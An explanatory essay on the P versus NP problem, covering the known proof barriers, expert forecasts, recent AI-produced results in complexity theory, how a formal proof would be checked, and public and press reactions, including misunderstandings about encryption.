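Three known theorems, called barriers, show that whole families of arguments can't settle whether P = NP. The relativization barrier (1975) rules out any argument that would still work if every machine could look up answers in the same fixed table, because P = NP with some tables and P ≠ NP with others. If standard cryptography is secure, the natural proofs barrier (1994) rules out arguments that rely on a property that most functions have, that is quick to recognise, and that no function that is easy to compute has. The algebrization barrier (2008) extends the first to arguments that replace true and false with numbers and polynomials, which had been the main way around it.

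### Is a proof close?

Fortnow predicted in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 10 June 2026) that people and machines, working separately or together, would not settle P versus NP in his lifetime. He said there was no viable approach, because a fast algorithm doesn't have to do anything we would recognise as looking for an answer.

Bill Gasarch made up an algorithm for the friends problem. It writes the network as a table of 0s and 1s, calculates certain numbers that describe the table (its eigenvalues), and answers "yes" if two of them, in positions given by prime numbers, differ by more than 1/*k*. The algorithm doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule it out, along with infinitely many others that may be just as strange.

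A reader replied that the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, also involves infinitely many algorithms, yet there is a simple proof that none of them solves it. Such proofs use diagonalization, in which you number the algorithms 1, 2, 3 and so on, then define a problem whose answer on input 7 is the opposite of algorithm 7's output, and likewise for every other number. No algorithm on the list can solve that problem. To prove P ≠ NP this way, you would also need the new problem to be in NP, so its "yes" answers would have to be quick to check. Relativization means that diagonalization alone can't produce such a problem.

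Fortnow repeated his forecast on Computational Complexity on 3 December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He compared pointing language models at the problem to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". A commenter called Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months. If so, Fortnow would have to be just as sure that people couldn't solve the problem in hundreds of years. This is a good reason to doubt a forecast that covers a whole lifetime, but a weaker reason to expect a proof soon. In October, Gasarch had listed conjectures that AI had just proved and that he had not expected anyone to prove in his lifetime, which is another reason to doubt the forecast.

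On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) took the opposite view in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writing that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had just seen AI systems settle several questions closely related to P versus NP.

### The nearest precedents

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a problem as hard as the friends problem. You have *n* statements and a list of rules such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must decide whether all the rules can hold at once. There are 2*ⁿ* combinations of true and false to try. People had found faster methods than trying them all, but the number of steps was still 2 raised to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*.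 The hypothesis was that this is true of every method.

Refuting the exponential time hypothesis does not make 3-SAT easy. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps for *n* statements would refute the hypothesis but still need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 statements. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ statements. Nobody could write down a puzzle that large, because the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

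Reactions were mixed, as the headline of AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) suggests. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said that researchers should give "a little more weight" to P = NP, according to Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that the result would not establish P = NP and that independent review was still under way. Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves began reviewing OpenAI's work. These responses were all fair, and Williams and Aaronson adjusted their views by about as much as the result justified.

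The closest precedent came on 23 November, when both companies proved a conjecture that people often call the algebraic version of P ≠ NP. It compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, you choose one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply them, and repeat for every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

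A table with 20 rows has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known method takes about 2*ⁿ* steps for *n* rows. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in polynomial time. This conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the formulas that are quick to calculate, and VNP contains those that, like the permanent, add up a huge number of cases.

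Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least about *n* to the power (ln *n*)^(1/3) steps, ignoring constants. The exponent grows very slowly, reaching 2 at about 3,000 rows, 3 at 530 billion, and 10 only when the number of rows has 435 digits. But it eventually passes any fixed number, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's exponent grows even more slowly because it has a fourth root instead of a cube root.

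新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its paper 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic did. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's has 30 pages and 440,000 lines. Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs do some sort of difficult "compression" and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book.

Experts quoted in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) were impressed but careful. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the work went far beyond previous techniques, but that mathematicians would have to find out how widely it applies. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new methods. His caveat is correct and doesn't belittle the result, because a method for the permanent has to work for any numbers and may only add and multiply, while an ordinary algorithm can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in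 any way.

The proof raised Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%, because he already expected VP ≠ VNP to be true. But it changed his mind about how soon someone might prove P ≠ NP. He was keeping to a standard he had set in advance. According to 新智元, he had told an interviewer a few days earlier that a result of exactly this kind would make him think AI might be about to settle P ≠ NP.

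On 24 November OpenAI settled how many steps it takes to multiply two *n* by *n* tables of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81, and for decades people tried to find the lowest possible exponent, called ω (omega). OpenAI's October release had shown that ω is at most 9/4, and the new proof showed that it is no lower. For tables with 1,000 rows, and ignoring constants, the usual method takes a billion steps, Strassen's takes 260 million, and an exponent of 9/4 gives 5.6 million.

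Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2. The number surprised him less than AI's ability to prove any lower bound above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. One reader of Fortnow's June post had guessed that machines would struggle to find proofs in complexity theory but might be good at designing algorithms. The October refutation fitted that guess, but the November results did not.

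Fortnow can reply that VP ≠ VNP and ω both concern calculations built from additions and multiplications. In June he had suggested trying easier problems before P ≠ NP, such as showing that 3-SAT and similar problems can't be solved in about *n*² steps, and he expected those attempts to fail too. If AI solves one of these problems, he will have less reason for his forecast.

### Two earlier claims

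In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, emailed a group of experts a roughly 100-page proof of P ≠ NP. Stephen Cook, who had posed the problem in 1971, called it a "relatively serious claim". Within days Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and many others were discussing it on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog and on a shared wiki. Aaronson had not yet found a mistake, but he doubted the proof enough to promise to add $200,000 to the prize if the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded it to Deolalikar.

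The critics found serious gaps in about a week. Deolalikar seemed to argue that the hard puzzles have no fast method because the solutions to large random examples tend to fall into widely separated clusters. One objection was that solutions also tend to cluster this way in a simpler kind of puzzle, where each rule specifies whether the number of true statements in a small group is odd or even. Those puzzles do have a fast method, so an argument that depended only on the clusters would wrongly imply that they don't. Deolalikar said he would repair the proof, but experts never accepted a corrected version.

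Deolalikar was a professional with a detailed argument, and experts still assumed he was probably wrong. They had good reason, since the mathematician Gerhard Woeginger had been keeping a list of claimed solutions that eventually had more than a hundred entries. So anyone who doubts an AI proof before checking it is treating the AI the way experts treated Deolalikar.

In 2023, Qingxiu Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities questioned GPT-4 about P versus NP in a 97-turn conversation, giving it roles such as an expert in mathematics. GPT-4 outlined a proof and concluded that P ≠ NP, in line with an earlier paper by two members of the team. The work attracted attention online, but complexity theorists did not accept the argument as a proof.

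They would have been right to reject it no matter who had written it. It was also fair to say that people had supplied much of the direction, because they chose the questions and two of them already had the answer in mind. Neither criticism would apply to a proof that a model found from a single prompt and that Lean accepted.

### The announcement

Suppose that next year an AI company uploads a paper called *P and NP are different*, with 300,000 lines of Lean. The company might not issue a press release. Aaronson says that by late November the companies had stopped issuing them and just uploaded papers, while he and his dinner guests kept checking their phones for the next paper.

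Many people would first call it another false proof, like Deolalikar's or those of the company that claimed in September to have solved all six remaining Millennium problems for $59,904. That would be a sensible guess about a proof from an unknown company with no Lean file, but less so about one from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose proofs Aaronson now assumes are correct unless he hears otherwise. Once several checkers had accepted the proof and experts had approved the formal statement, calling it false would be discounting the achievement.

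An argument about who was first would probably follow. After the VP ≠ VNP proofs came out, OpenAI stated in its update log that it had obtained its result on 6 November, more than two weeks before Anthropic published. It offered no evidence and said it would leave the question of priority to mathematicians. They would be fair to ignore the earlier date, as they would if a professor claimed to have had an unpublished proof. A company could avoid this problem by publishing a hash of its proof as soon as the proof was finished. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes completely if the file changes, so the company could prove the date later without revealing the proof in advance.

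The proof might not come from a company. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a swarm that is searching for one. If the swarm succeeded, many people would say humans deserved the credit. They could make a fair case for whoever designed the search, but a weaker one for someone who had paid for an hour of computing.

### Checking the statement

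The formal statement would be the most important thing to check in the first few days. One public Lean version of P versus NP had already turned out to define NP wrongly, and OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem was slightly weaker than the company had announced. It would therefore be fair to ask whether the proof proved the right thing, whether an AI or a person wrote it.

The definitions are easy to get wrong. For example, the formal definition of an algorithm might let it multiply two numbers of any size in one step. Starting from 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with 323 million digits, so a calculation with few steps could involve an enormous amount of work on very long numbers. The theorem might then be true of these imaginary machines without implying anything about real ones.

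Checkers could test the definitions by using them to prove known facts. For example, they could prove that P is contained in NP, that the halting problem is outside NP, and that a fast method for the friends problem gives a fast method for every problem in NP. The faulty definition that put every yes-or-no problem in NP would have failed the halting problem test. The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof similarly wrote stronger tests for it to pass.

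In June, Fortnow warned people not to waste their time on Lean because complexity theory is so messy to formalize. He couldn't get an AI to write a full Lean proof of even the trivial fact that P is closed under complement. This means that if you can quickly answer a yes-or-no question, you can quickly answer its opposite. His complaint was reasonable then, but by the end of October OpenAI had published a Lean version of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is also about the running time of ordinary algorithms.

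Critics would also look for differences between the Lean file and the paper. Aaronson expects people to use small ones to deny that AI has solved anything, and he says he has run out of patience with such people. He is right that an unused piece of Lean code doesn't make a theorem false, but some differences matter. According to 新智元, OpenAI's VP ≠ VNP paper covers both exact and approximate methods of computing the permanent, while its Lean proof covers only exact ones. It is fair to point out that Lean hasn't checked the part about approximation, but this doesn't cast doubt on the main theorem.

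### What the experts would say

Specialists would begin reading the paper at once, and some would recognise parts of it. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper lists Claude as its only author but cites more than a hundred earlier works, the oldest a 1918 work by G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. A proof of P ≠ NP would probably also rely on a lot of human work. If it failed to credit that work, people would be right to complain, as they did about OpenAI's unit distance and Yang–Mills proofs.

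Dismissing the whole proof as a combination of known ideas would be much less fair. Gasarch joked in October that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, unlike most mathematicians, who have new ideas and write them up well. VP ≠ VNP shows why the objection is weak here. Diagonalization is very old, but for more than forty years nobody knew how to use it to prove Valiant's conjecture.

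Other experts would ask how the proof gets past the three barriers. Asking this about Deolalikar's proof was a quick way to look for mistakes, but if Lean had already accepted a proof, the question would help experts understand it. Aaronson thinks that diagonalization lets the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, but he doesn't yet know how they avoid an algebraic form of relativization. He still accepts the proofs, since his difficulty in explaining them is not evidence of a mistake.

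The proof might also establish much less than people believe. To show that P ≠ NP, it would only have to prove that the friends problem needs slightly more than polynomial time. Most experts think it needs exponential time, and the difference could be as large as the one between Anthropic's limit for the permanent and the 2*ⁿ* steps of the best known method. It would then be fair to call the bound weak, and specialists would have plenty left to prove. But it would be discounting to say that AI therefore hadn't really settled P versus NP, because the official problem has never required a stronger bound.

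If nobody could follow the argument, people would repeat the complaint about the Riemann proof, that a theorem without an explanation teaches us little. The complaint would be fairer for P versus NP than for most problems. Fortnow says that we have no real way to understand computation, and researchers have always hoped that a proof would provide one. A proof that didn't would still be valid, but it would disappoint people who had said for years that they wanted that understanding.

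Someone would also say that the real test was another problem, and they could point to one that has been in print for decades. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in. In one, P ≠ NP but hard examples are so rare that typical ones are easy to solve. In others, some problems are hard even for typical examples, and in some of those worlds you can build secure codes. A proof of P ≠ NP would leave several of the five possible. Researchers could reasonably ask AI to find out which one is ours, and they would be moving the goalposts only if they also said that P ≠ NP had never mattered.

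### The press and encryption

Most newspaper readers would probably want to know whether their bank accounts were safe. A proof of P ≠ NP would neither threaten encryption nor make it secure.

P ≠ NP means that every fast algorithm for the friends problem gets at least some examples wrong. A secure code has to meet a much stronger requirement, that nearly every key is hard to break. Even if P ≠ NP and a code were based on a problem outside P, a fast algorithm could still break 999,999 of every million keys, leaving almost nobody who used the code safe.

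Common codes also depend on problems other than the friends problem. RSA, which protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Nobody has shown that factoring is as hard as the friends problem, so there could be a fast way to do it even if P ≠ NP. In 1994, Peter Shor discovered a fast method that would work on a large enough quantum computer.

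A proof that P = NP would be much more alarming, but it might not break anything either. If the new algorithm took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, finding a 256-bit key would take about 10²⁴¹ steps, far more than the roughly 10⁷⁷ needed to try every possible key. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that runs all possible programs side by side and would already find solutions in polynomial time if P = NP, but it is far too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer who used to work at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios that almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

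If the algorithm were fast, people would disagree about whether to celebrate. Fortnow would prefer that outcome because the algorithm could help cure diseases. Gasarch commented that it would first break cryptography, and he doubts that civilisation would get through that period in good shape.

Much of the coverage in November mixed up the two possible answers to P versus NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, explain the difference well, but the summary line says that if AI solves P versus NP, "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk". That could be true only if P = NP, and most experts expect P ≠ NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) treated P versus NP and Valiant's conjecture as one problem, describing it as both a Millennium Prize Problem and a nearly 50-year-old question in algebraic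 complexity. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) had warned readers about this mistake three days earlier.

Social media posts were more dramatic. Raw Story quotes an airline captain who wrote, "P = NP is next", and a businessman who posted that bitcoin would be worth nothing. Another user wrote, more accurately, that a practical algorithm would be dangerous but a purely theoretical proof would change little by itself.

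Rumours made the confusion worse. As early as 12 October, *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026) quoted a security expert at Johns Hopkins who said, "We might lose public key cryptography." On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the AI companies were withholding at least one major result in cryptography, though he was much less sure what it might be. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) was more sceptical and gave a reason to think the companies were not withholding any.

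The rumours were partly true. In early December the US National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) attributes the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also says that talk of "cracked" encryption was wrong and that much of the early speculation looked like a misreading of Aaronson. *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a report that government agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the recent advances.

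AI can weaken a particular code even if P versus NP remains unsolved. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Around the end of November the company published an algorithm that could, in theory, attack problems about structured lattices, which are regular patterns of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many of the new codes designed to withstand quantum computers depend on these problems being hard.

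Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, points out that the attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. He recommends using codes based on several mathematical problems, including hash functions, so that one discovery can't break them all. This is good advice, though his company builds systems based on hash functions and could benefit from it.

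If an AI proved P ≠ NP next year, some reporters would probably say that encryption was doomed and others that it was finally secure. Correcting either group would not be discounting the AI's work, because the proof would make no difference to your bank. The same would have been true of a human's proof, such as Deolalikar's, if it had worked.

### "Everyone already believed it"

Some members of the public would refuse to believe the proof. Aaronson passes on a friend's observation that the Millennium problems attracted crackpot solutions for years, and that the real solutions now attract crackpot refutations. Others would be unimpressed and say that everyone already knew the answer.

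Nearly all experts already think P ≠ NP. In Gasarch's three polls of researchers, the share who thought so rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among those he counted as experts on the problem, it was 99% in 2019. The polls don't measure how sure each person is, so Aaronson's estimate of 96% is more useful for that.

Information theory measures how surprising news is. If you gave an event a probability *p*, learning that it happened gives you log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. Learning that a fair coin landed heads gives you one bit, and learning that it landed heads four times in a row gives you four.

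| News | Probability you gave it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP is true | 96% | 0.06 bits |
| P = NP is true | 4% | 4.6 bits |
| Somebody proves P ≠ NP within a year | 5% (illustrative) | 4.3 bits |
| Somebody proves P ≠ NP within a year | 50% (illustrative) | 1 bit |

Someone who agrees with Aaronson would learn almost nothing from being told that P ≠ NP is true. But if that person had given a proof only a 5% chance of appearing within the year, its arrival would surprise them about as much as the discovery that P = NP. People who greet a proof with "everyone already believed it" are considering only the news that P ≠ NP is true, and not the news that it has been proved. Fortnow is the clearest example of the difference, since he firmly believes that P ≠ NP and just as firmly expects never to see a proof.

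The remark would therefore be a fair correction to a headline saying that AI had overturned computer science. Someone who used it to suggest that the proof had been easy or expected would be discounting the achievement, unless they had written down a forecast like the one in the last row. Aaronson has written that a proof is not far off, so he could fairly say he was less surprised than Fortnow.

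Surprise is also a poor measure of importance. The winning numbers in a six-from-49 lottery carry about 24 bits of information, but we learn nothing about the world from them. A proof of P ≠ NP would matter even to someone already 96% sure that P ≠ NP, because experts' confident beliefs are sometimes wrong. In 2026 alone, AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which most experts had believed, and showed that ω is not 2. Someone who holds 25 beliefs, each with 96% confidence, should expect about one of them to be false, without knowing which until somebody finds a proof.
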